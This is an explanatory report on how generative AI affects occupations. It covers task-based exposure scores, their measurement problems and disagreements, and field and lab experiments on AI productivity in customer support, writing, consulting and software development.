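# Which Occupations Gain and Which Lose from Generative AI

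## Jobs as bundles of tasks, and what counts as a gain or a loss

Generative AI is software that writes text and computer code, makes images and answers questions, using patterns learned from very large collections of such material. It entered ordinary working life after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its use varies widely by occupation. In US survey answers from August 2025 to May 2026, the average share of workers in an occupation who used generative AI on the job was 45%, with a range from 5% to 87% (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, revised November 2026).

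Economists who study how generative AI affects people's livelihoods usually start from tasks rather than whole jobs. A task is a distinct piece of work, such as reconciling a bank statement, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks that one person does. AI may take over one task, speed up another and leave the rest unchanged, so a job title alone is little help in predicting how a worker will fare.

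### A bookkeeper, task by task

The United States had about 1.6 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2024, and their median pay in 2025 was $24.36 an hour. O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in a US government database, divides their work into 28 tasks. Some are clerical, such as coding documents, matching order forms with invoices and copying figures from a journal into a ledger, while others take a grasp of the business, such as spotting discrepancies or answering questions about a particular account. Bookkeepers also prepare the payroll, deposit cheques and answer the telephone. A language model can suggest a code for an invoice from its wording or draft a reply to a supplier, but it cannot count the cash in a till.

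Researchers define exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that generative AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not predict harm to workers. Dominski and colleagues stress that exposure describes what the technology can do, not whether employers use it to replace workers or to help them.

Most of this research takes its task descriptions from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor funds through a grant to North Carolina's Department of Commerce. It holds more than 19,000 task statements and covers 923 occupations in detail. Workers and occupational experts rate how important, relevant and frequent each task is. O*NET staff update part of the database each quarter. The August 2026 release, for example, brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). Some descriptions are therefore older than the tools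 researchers use them to assess. The descriptions are also coarse. For example, one task for tax preparers is to prepare a return, which includes every step from collecting the client's papers to authorising the finished form. Dominski and colleagues split the O*NET tasks into 99,157 smaller pieces before scoring them.

Employers cannot always separate the tasks in a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give the example of professionals who file their own travel expense claims because only they know why they spent the money. Likewise, the person who has coded the previous fifty invoices is often best placed to notice that one looks wrong. When employers automate one task, a person usually keeps doing the others.

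The task-based approach goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who wanted to know why firms that bought computers also hired more graduates. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and gave bookkeepers as an example of workers whose calculations computers had taken over. In their model output is $Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$, where $L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ nonroutine labour, $C$ computing power and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1. Computing power substitutes for routine labour, so cheaper computers lower the routine wage. It also makes nonroutine labour more productive, so an hour of problem-solving yields more as $C$ grows. In US data the model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from tasks changing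 within occupations.

### Automation, augmentation and what a bookkeeper knows

Automation means AI does a task in place of the worker. For example, software reads the bank feed, matches each payment to an invoice and posts the entry without the bookkeeper's involvement. Augmentation means the worker still does the task but produces more with AI's help. For example, a bookkeeper who has to explain a jump in costs to the owner asks a chatbot for a draft, corrects it and sends it in a third of the time.

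Generative AI can automate or augment the same task. A bookkeeper automates the work if she gives an AI two lists of transactions and accepts the result, but augments it if she asks why the totals differ and then fixes the ledger herself. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, distinguish the two using records from the AI company Anthropic, which classifies requests to its model Claude by whether they substitute for the user's labour or complement it. They now call the second kind of use "complementary" rather than "augmentative", because growth theorists already use "labour-augmenting" for technology that multiplies effective labour in the production function.

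Whether AI automates or augments an occupation's work doesn't determine whether the occupation gains or loses. If AI lets one bookkeeper keep the books of two firms, and hardly any new firms want a bookkeeper, the occupation shrinks even though AI has augmented it. The result depends partly on how much more customers buy once the work gets cheaper.

Workers' knowledge can also be divided into codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach. For a bookkeeper, it includes the rule that every debit needs a matching credit, the due date of the payroll return, and the number the firm's manual assigns to each type of expense. Tacit knowledge comes only with experience. After ten years at a builders' merchant, a bookkeeper knows that one supplier always invoices twice in December, and can tell a typing error from a discrepancy that should be raised privately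 with the owner.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that generative AI is especially good with codified knowledge, because so much of it already exists as text. Tacit knowledge used to be a firmer limit on what computers could do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," and Autor, Levy and Murnane used this to explain why computers could not do nonroutine work, since a programmer had to spell out each step. According to Autor and Thompson (2026) in *Beyond Job Displacement*, modern AI has arguably overcome this limit, because it learns from examples without anyone having to state the rules.

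Both views can be true. A model that has seen thousands of ledgers may well learn to recognize a suspicious one. But it cannot learn about the supplier's December habit until someone gives it the merchant's records, as firms do when they connect AI to their own files. It is safer to treat tacit knowledge as harder for AI to acquire, but not impossible.

### Four outcomes that can part company

People who argue about whether AI is good for bookkeepers often have different outcomes in mind. One is output per hour, measured here by the number of clients whose books a bookkeeper can keep. Another is hourly pay, which need not follow output. A third is the number of jobs. The broadest is lifetime welfare, which is how well off a worker is over time, counting pay, prices, the cost of changing jobs and the quality of the work.

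When AI raises output per worker, the number of jobs can fall or rise, depending on how much demand grows. Consider a hypothetical town with 100 bookkeepers who have ten clients each. AI takes over coding and matching transactions, so each bookkeeper can now handle 16 clients. The service gets cheaper and the number of clients grows from 1,000 to 1,200, which takes 75 bookkeepers. Output per hour has risen by 60%, but a quarter of the jobs are gone. If the lower price had instead raised the number of clients to 1,760, the town would have needed 110 bookkeepers.

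| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per bookkeeper | 10 | 16 |
| Experienced bookkeepers | 60 at $28 an hour | 60 at $27 an hour |
| Junior bookkeepers | 40 at $18 an hour | 15 at $17 an hour |
| All bookkeepers | 100 | 75 |
| Average hourly pay | $24 | $25 |

Average pay is misleading here. It has risen by a dollar even though every kind of bookkeeper in the town earns a dollar less than before, because all 25 of the bookkeepers who are gone were low-paid juniors.

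When computers arrived, bookkeeping jobs in the US became fewer but better paid. Autor and Thompson estimate that the number of US bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Computers also changed the work of stock and inventory clerks, but their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million and their average pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Which of the two occupations gained therefore depends on whether one measures jobs or pay.

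Neither pair of numbers measures welfare. A comparison of 1980 with 2018 would not show that a clerk lost her job in 1990 and spent eight months out of work. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that most theoretical models likewise compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after everyone has adjusted, and leave out the unemployment and mismatched skills in between.

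### The average worker, the incumbents and the people who never get in

In the invented town, the average bookkeeping wage is a dollar an hour higher, but incumbents, meaning those already in the job when AI arrived, earn a dollar an hour less if they stay. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year loses $2,000 in pay, which leaves her worse off unless the things she buys have become about 3.6% cheaper. The 25 people who would have become junior bookkeepers lose a job at $17 or $18 an hour and the usual way into a job at $27, even if the firms sacked nobody and simply left posts empty as juniors moved on.

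This last group is hard to find in the data because the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A school-leaver who applied for forty bookkeeping posts and got none does not count as an unemployed bookkeeper. An occupation's unemployment rate can therefore stay flat while the occupation becomes harder to enter.

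The same change can also hurt workers already in an occupation and help newcomers who earned less elsewhere. According to Autor and Thompson, the influx of less specialised workers into stock-keeping held down the pay of those already there, but it gave work to people who could not have got the job before.

An occupation's average pay can rise because its workforce changes, even if similar workers earn no more than before. Dominski and colleagues compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, and ranked occupations by how much their exposure had risen as AI improved. For each standard deviation of that rise, roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computing job, average hourly pay grew by about 2% more. That difference disappeared when they compared workers with similar characteristics: the estimate was then −0.09%, with a standard error of 0.64. Per standard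 deviation, the share of full-time workers under 30 fell by 1.6 percentage points and the share with a degree rose by 1.8. The 2% estimate also lost statistical significance when they allowed for differences between industries, but the comparison is still a good reason to check whether a pay figure tracks people or job titles.

### Exposed against less exposed

Autor, Levy and Murnane described an experiment that would settle what computers do to work, in which the price of computing collapses in only one of two identical economies that do not trade with each other. Nobody can run that experiment for AI either, so researchers compare occupations within one economy. They measure how employment or pay changed in the more exposed occupations and subtract the change over the same months in the less exposed ones.

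Researchers subtract the pay change in other occupations from the pay change in exposed ones to remove whatever moved both groups equally, such as general inflation. This also removes any effect of AI that both groups shared. If AI changes pay by $a$ in exposed occupations and by $b$ in the others, the study estimates $a - b$. An estimate of −3% is equally consistent with AI cutting pay by 5% in exposed occupations and 2% in the others, and with AI raising pay by 1% in exposed occupations and 4% in the others.

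Brynjolfsson and colleagues use US payroll records from the company ADP to estimate that, in June 2026, exposed occupations employed 19% fewer people aged 22 to 25 than they would have if youth employment there had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. This shortfall combines a loss in the exposed occupations with a gain in the others. Since November 2022, the number of workers in this age group had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. Without the growth in less exposed occupations, the shortfall would have been about 11%. Some of that growth may consist of young people who took those jobs because they couldn't get exposed ones, in which case the method counts them twice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap and do not claim that AI caused it.

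About two fifths of the decline that Dominski and colleagues estimate among workers under 30 comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average. Registered nurses contribute as much as customer service representatives to the estimate for young workers without a degree, even though the number of nurses in that group rose.

The comparison occupations are not free of AI either. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of how AI affects pay for schooling and experience, states that its method requires only that AI's abilities grew more in the exposed occupations than in the others. That is enough to detect a change in what employers pay for a degree relative to years on the job, but not to show whether wages as a whole went up.

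Raw employment counts avoid the subtraction, but nobody knows what they would have been without AI. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

Estimating absolute effects from relative ones requires a model of the whole economy, and the result depends on the model's inputs. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found that employment and wages fell more in US local labour markets with more AI adoption, and then built such a model to estimate the national effect. In the model, each additional firm per thousand that adopts AI changes the share of the population in work by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much money AI saves.

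## How studies score occupations for exposure to generative AI

Studies that compare more and less exposed occupations rank them with a score. Some researchers base the score on what AI could do in each occupation, and others base it on what people already use AI for. The two methods rank dishwashers similarly but receptionists differently, so a study's comparison depends on which score it uses.

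### Beta, task by task

The most used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), published in *Science* in 2024. For each of the 19,265 tasks then in O*NET, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without any loss of quality. They counted quality as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped.

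The rubric used by Eloundou and colleagues has three main labels. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes. It falls into a middle group if the chatbot alone could not do this but extra software built on top of the model could. Otherwise it is unexposed. The researchers concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and chose it because raters find it easy to interpret.

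People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both applied the rubric. The people were contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI models' answers, and the researchers themselves. They mostly rated O*NET's roughly 2,000 "detailed work activities", which different occupations share, and usually did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. For example, the activity of carrying out sales or other financial transactions covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and an online merchant who emails a receipt. GPT-4 rated each task together with its occupation. Under the standard scoring, people and GPT-4 agreed on 65.6% of tasks, but their averages for whole occupations were much closer.

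The score, called beta, is a weighted average, $\beta = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is 1 for a directly exposed task, one half for a task that needs extra software and 0 for an unexposed one. The weights $w_i$ add up to one, and tasks that O*NET lists as core get twice the weight of supplemental ones.

A bookkeeper might have five equally weighted tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time she spends drafting replies to suppliers and explaining a jump in costs in writing. To speed up matching payments with invoices and preparing the payroll, she would need software that connects the model to the firm's accounts. AI doesn't help her take cheques to the bank. Her beta is $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.6$. If O*NET listed the trip to the bank as supplemental, its weight would halve and her beta would rise to 0.67.

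Beta counts a task that needs extra software as half exposed, so it hides how much of an occupation's exposure depends on that software. A bookkeeper with two directly exposed tasks, two that need extra software and one unexposed task scores 0.6, the same as an occupation with three directly exposed tasks and two unexposed ones. Eloundou and colleagues therefore also publish alpha, which counts the tasks that need software as unexposed, and zeta, which counts them as fully exposed. The bookkeeper scores 0.4 on alpha and 0.8 on zeta, while the other occupation scores 0.6 on both.

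Giving half weight to tasks that need extra software is a convention, and Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle what the weight should be. They find that, with GPT-4's original ratings and half weight, 36.2 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. That number falls to 5.5 million if these tasks count for nothing and rises to 74.1 million if they count in full.

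Beta also doesn't account for how important each task is, beyond the split between core and supplemental tasks. Eloundou and colleagues admit that this produces some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

### Abilities and patents

Felten, Raj and Seamans published their index in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and based it on abilities rather than tasks. According to *Practice Makes Perfect*, they matched ten applications of AI to the 52 abilities in O*NET, then scored each occupation by how prevalent and important those abilities are in it. The applications are fields, such as image recognition and language modelling, where researchers track progress with standard tests. A job that draws on reading and reasoning therefore scores high regardless of its specific tasks. Despite the different method, the index has a correlation of 0.85 with beta across 889 occupations, according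 to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026).

Webb (2020) compared the text of patents with the text of O*NET tasks. An occupation scores high if inventors have patented things that do what its workers do. He scored exposure to software, robots and AI separately.

### What chat logs record

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into O*NET tasks, and the company has used it to build a score called observed exposure. Under the formula set out by Mouchel and colleagues, a task counts only if the logs contain at least 100 work-related uses of it and its beta rating is at least one half. Each task that counts gets a weight between 0.5 and 1, and automated use raises the weight more than augmenting use does. If only two of the bookkeeper's five tasks qualify, with weights of 0.9 and 0.6, and all five take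 equal time, her observed exposure is 0.3.

Anthropic (2026) found that 68% of Claude use is for tasks rated in 2023 as ones a model can do directly, and only 3% is for tasks rated unexposed. This is reasonably good support for beta. But observed exposure is not an independent check on beta, because any task that GPT-4 rated unexposed in 2023 is scored zero, however often people now use Claude for it.

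Anthropic also sorts conversations into automating and augmenting ones. Its January 2026 report classed 45% as automating and 52% as augmenting, according to the blog post *Anthropic Economic Index Reveals How AI Reshapes Work* (2026). The split depends heavily on the product, and the same task can be labeled differently in different programs. In Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Across all kinds of output, people left Claude more discretion in Claude Code, and Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to people delegating more of the same tasks.

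Microsoft's score comes from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 200,000 US conversations with the free chatbot Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. A language model labelled what the user was trying to do and, separately, what the AI did. When someone asks how to clear a paper jam, for example, the user is operating office equipment and the AI is teaching. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of labels did not overlap.

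They then computed an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. A work activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Its value is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, multiplied by the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. For example, shares of 80% and 50% give a value of 0.4. The occupation's score averages these values, weighted by each activity's importance, over the user's side and the AI's side. The scores correlate at 0.73 with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

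### Asking workers instead

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important activities in her occupation and asked which of them she did and which she regularly used generative AI for.

Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half do in only 40% of occupations. Fewer than 3% of tasks have at least half of workers using AI for them, and no task exceeds 70%. A worker's occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI. When the researchers predicted whether a worker used AI for a given task, the task alone explained 11% of the variation, and the task and the worker's identity together explained 44%. Exposure scores are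 assigned to occupations, so a bookkeeper who uses AI for everything has the same score as one who never uses it.

Bick and colleagues are sceptical of scores built on chat logs. They compared their survey with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. They argue that much of the problem is that the companies usually classify conversations without knowing the user's job. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", an activity that O*NET lists only for occupations with 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do it as part of another task, such as preparing a legal brief. The logs also exclude people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues consider some other researchers' proxies likely to be inaccurate, including those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll study also draws on Claude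 data.

The companies' own data support this criticism. For some business users who reported their occupations, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* classifies nearly half of occupation-specific use as tasks that belong to other occupations. In Anthropic's June report, managers make up 23% of the Claude users who answered its survey, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions.

Surveys miss some AI use too, because workers can report only the use they know about. If an employer gives half its customer calls to a chatbot, the remaining staff may truthfully answer that they don't use AI. A survey of workers therefore measures augmentation well but automation poorly. This probably explains part of the disagreement between sources about customer service representatives. The Decoder reports that they rank near the top of Anthropic's observed exposure, along with programmers. Anthropic's data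 include automated requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. In the survey, only 30% of customer service representatives report using AI, about half what zeta predicts.

### The IMF's attempt to separate shielded jobs from threatened ones

In *Gen-AI*, International Monetary Fund economists Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) started with the exposure index by Felten, Raj and Seamans and gave each occupation a second score for complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to assist its workers instead of replacing them. They based this score on O*NET data about the preparation a job requires and its working conditions, such as how much it involves face-to-face discussion, responsibility for other people's health or serious consequences of error. They reason that some work would stay under human control even if AI could do it, because people would not accept a verdict from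 an unsupervised machine.

Judges and surgeons are rated as exposed but shielded, while telemarketers and many clerical workers are rated as exposed and threatened. In advanced economies, about 60% of jobs are highly exposed. Shielded jobs make up 27% of all employment and threatened jobs make up 33%.

This is a sensible way to divide exposed jobs, but the second score is a forecast about law and custom, which can change. The protection may also work differently from what the word "complementarity" suggests. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 5% of the workers who prescribe medical treatments or devices use AI to do so, compared with the 26% predicted from the task's exposure rating. Responsibility seems, so far, to keep AI out of such tasks, which protects workers from being replaced in them but also leaves them without AI's help.

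### Where the rankings agree

| Source | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4's beta | Mathematicians, court reporters, proofreaders | Manual occupations |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Interpreters and translators, writers, mathematicians | Nursing assistants, forestry workers |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | Programmers, customer service workers | Manual occupations |
| Bick and colleagues, share of workers using AI | Computer research scientists (87%), information security analysts (85%) | Animal caretakers (5%), receptionists (8%) |

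All the methods put physical work near the bottom. When *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applied beta to job advertisements, dishwashers and short-order cooks both scored 0.04. Writing, analysis and programming generally rank high.

Much of the agreement comes from this easy separation of desk work from physical work. Mouchel and colleagues tested how well GPT-4's ratings identify the tasks for which people use Claude. In random pairs of one task with recorded use and one without, GPT-4 had rated the task with recorded use higher 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks GPT-4 had rated at one half or more, the figure drops to 54%, little better than chance.

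Scores for the same desk job can therefore vary widely between studies. Tomlinson and colleagues give legal support workers an average score of 0.06, the same as helpers in the construction trades. Paralegals, who belong to that group, score 0.86 in the updated index by Mouchel and colleagues. The scales differ, but paralegals would seem to have low exposure on the first and high exposure on the second.

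Exposure scores predict adoption moderately well. Bick and colleagues compared several scores with the share of workers in each occupation who use AI:

| Score | Correlation with adoption |
|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.73 |
| Zeta | 0.70 |
| Beta | 0.63 |
| Webb | 0.48 |
| Alpha | 0.21 |

The index that predates ChatGPT best predicts AI use. In South Korea, too, occupations that score higher on this type of index use AI more, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026).

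Zeta overestimates AI use in some clerical jobs. It predicts that 54% of receptionists and 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 8% and 17% do. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential records, fixed procedures and limited technical skills hold clerical workers back. Zeta underestimates use among special education teachers, at 71% against a predicted 39%, perhaps because they have more say over how they work. Construction equipment operators, at 61% against a predicted 20%, are harder to explain. Some occupations in the survey have as few as 20 respondents, so the figure for any one occupation deserves little weight.

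The scores also differ in how closely they track pay. Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, and most later indices agree. Tomlinson and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.13 between AI applicability and wages. They suspect the difference arises partly because earlier studies weighted every occupation equally, regardless of how many people worked in it.

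### How fast the ratings date

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks against the AI of early 2023. Much of the extra software they envisioned now exists, and standard AI agents can browse the web and work in spreadsheets. If an agent can now match the bookkeeper's payments and prepare her payroll without special software, both tasks become directly exposed and her beta rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Her zeta stays at 0.8 because it already counted those tasks in full. This may be why zeta tracks adoption in 2025 and 2026 much better than alpha does.

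Rerunning the rubric with newer models gives different scores depending on the model. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues gave the original rubric to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models, which disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

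Exposure scores also depend on the rating method, even when AI's capabilities stay the same. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric for a 2026 AI agent and had seven openly available models apply it. The average task score rose from 0.35 under the original ratings to 0.47. They then gave the same models passages from news and research, along with data on working conditions, and told them to split each task into steps and score it by the step that takes the most time. The average fell to 0.31.

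Some occupations' exposure scores changed a lot in the version that Mouchel and colleagues also fitted to Claude usage. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. The new instructions gave more weight to the parts of a job that someone has to do in person or in real time. Better AI cannot explain why the score for court reporters fell.

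One way around the problem is to test AI on real work. Lund and colleagues point to the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents actual freelance projects. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Scores based on what AI could do in 2023, or even in 2025, can still rank occupations usefully, as the adoption figures show, but their absolute values mean little now.

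Usage scores also go out of date because the users change, so studies of the same occupations can reach different conclusions depending on when their data were collected. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) relates each occupation's share of Claude conversations to the US government's projection of its job growth from 2024 to 2034. The relationship is positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero for conversations from December 2024, and negative and statistically significant for those from February 2026.

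### The direction of the effect

Even a perfect and current exposure score would not show whether an occupation gains or loses. The Microsoft score separates what AI does from what it helps people do, but Tomlinson and colleagues warn that it would be a mistake to expect job losses where AI does the work and higher wages where it assists.

Whether an occupation gains or loses depends on which tasks remain for people, whether AI makes the occupation easier to enter, and how customers respond to lower prices. Task ratings include none of these, though some researchers measure ease of entry with a separate index. In the invented town, the number of bookkeepers could shrink or grow depending on how customers respond, but their beta is the same either way.

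## Who works faster with AI: experiments by task and by experience

Researchers who gave AI to workers have mostly measured smaller gains than the halving of task time that Eloundou and colleagues used as their threshold. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence up to September 2025, put the rise in productivity at 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in experiments inside companies. Gains also varied widely among people doing the same job, and in most early experiments the weakest workers gained the most.

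### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American seller of business software. An assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, suggested replies based on each chat, which the agent could send, change or ignore. The company introduced it mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the training sessions, so colleagues on the same team got the tool at different times, and the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

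With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour, or 0.30 more on a base of 1.97. They finished each chat about four minutes sooner and handled more chats at once, while customer satisfaction stayed the same. Managers chose who got the tool, and those agents were already more productive than the ones who never got it, so the estimated gain falls from 24% to 15% after adjusting for differences between individual agents and their time in the job.

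Weaker and newer customer-support agents gained the most from an AI assistant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ranked agents by speed, resolution rate and customer ratings. With the assistant, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the top fifth did not improve significantly and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 issues an hour, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Newcomers with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate other newcomers took eight to ten months to reach.

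The AI tool appears to have narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger agents, and this isn't just because agents who do badly one month often do better the next without any help. If that were the explanation, the strongest agents' output should also have dropped after the tool arrived, and it did not.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar tool at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which randomly chose the agents who got it. These agents handle refunds, returns and delivery problems on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, often in several chats at once. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents who had it finished chats faster and got better ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as other agents' customers did, so the better ratings don't show that they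 solved more problems.

The weakest agents improved most at Alibaba too, but the top fifth got worse. Their customers rated them lower and contacted support again more often. Ni and colleagues think the tool interrupted these agents' routines, because the agents spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly when they used it.

### Writing and consulting

About two months after ChatGPT came out, Noy and Zhang ran the experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They asked 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, managers and data analysts, to do two short writing tasks from their own line of work. The tasks included press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Half the participants could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations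 graded the work without knowing who had used it.

People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and people with it took 11 minutes less and got grades 0.45 standard deviations higher. The correlation between grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 among people without ChatGPT and 0.14 among people with it. With ChatGPT, people who had scored badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, and people who had scored well kept their grades. Both groups saved about ten minutes, so ChatGPT narrowed the gap in quality but had little effect on the gap in speed.

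Most participants handed in what ChatGPT wrote with little or no editing. A third said they submitted its first answer unchanged, and those who edited it spent about three minutes on it. Graders scored the participants' work no higher than raw ChatGPT output. The tasks suited this approach because they required no facts about a particular employer and nobody checked accuracy. For that reason, Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs.

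Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied AI's effect on harder work in a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), using GPT-4, the strongest model then available. Half of the consultants did up to 18 product-development tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it. Graders gave their work at least 5.7 on average, against 4.4 for the others. According to Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, consultants who ranked in the bottom half before the experiment improved by about 43% and those in the top half by 17%.

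For the other consultants, the researchers picked a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. The consultants had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews with customers and staff. Without AI, 84% reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance, since each had only about 120 people. Although the group with the lesson was correct less often than the consultants without AI, it took 26 minutes instead of 38, and graders found its answers more coherent.

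Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on either side of it, and the consultants could not tell which side a task was on. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so that task may well be easy for AI now, but people who use a newer model still have to find out where it fails.

Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows gaps between people with different amounts of schooling, who rarely do the same job for the same employer. Between September and November 2025, they gave 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 an email from a fictional boss. Participants had to use several sources to work out what had gone wrong in the business, then write a reply proposing a solution. Some, chosen at random, could use GPT-4.1.

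Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less education. With AI the gap was 0.14, because the less educated improved by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.83. In the chat logs, the more educated wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work somewhat better, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

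This task resembles the one that GPT-4 users got wrong at BCG, but here AI had the opposite effect. However, the Argentine task needed no specialist knowledge, the model was newer, and nobody had chosen the task to be difficult for AI.

### Programming

Software developers leave detailed records of their work, which makes them easier to study than most office workers. Researchers usually measure their output in pull requests, which are batches of changes that a developer submits for a colleague to check before they join the main program. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers in 2022 and 2023. The companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested the next lines of code as a person typed.

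Cui and colleagues found that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, the only company where they had data on seniority and hiring dates, junior developers and recent hires used Copilot more and gained more. Only 8.5% of developers there had signed up two weeks after the invitation.

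Skilled developers worked more slowly with AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects, whose code is public. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, between February and June 2025.

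Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers fixed the list of tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI, so the developers could not look more productive by splitting work into smaller pieces. The sample is small, though, and the slowdown could be as little as 2% or as much as 39%.

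METR (2026) started a new trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI and the new recruits were 4% faster, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considers both unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks from the trial. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

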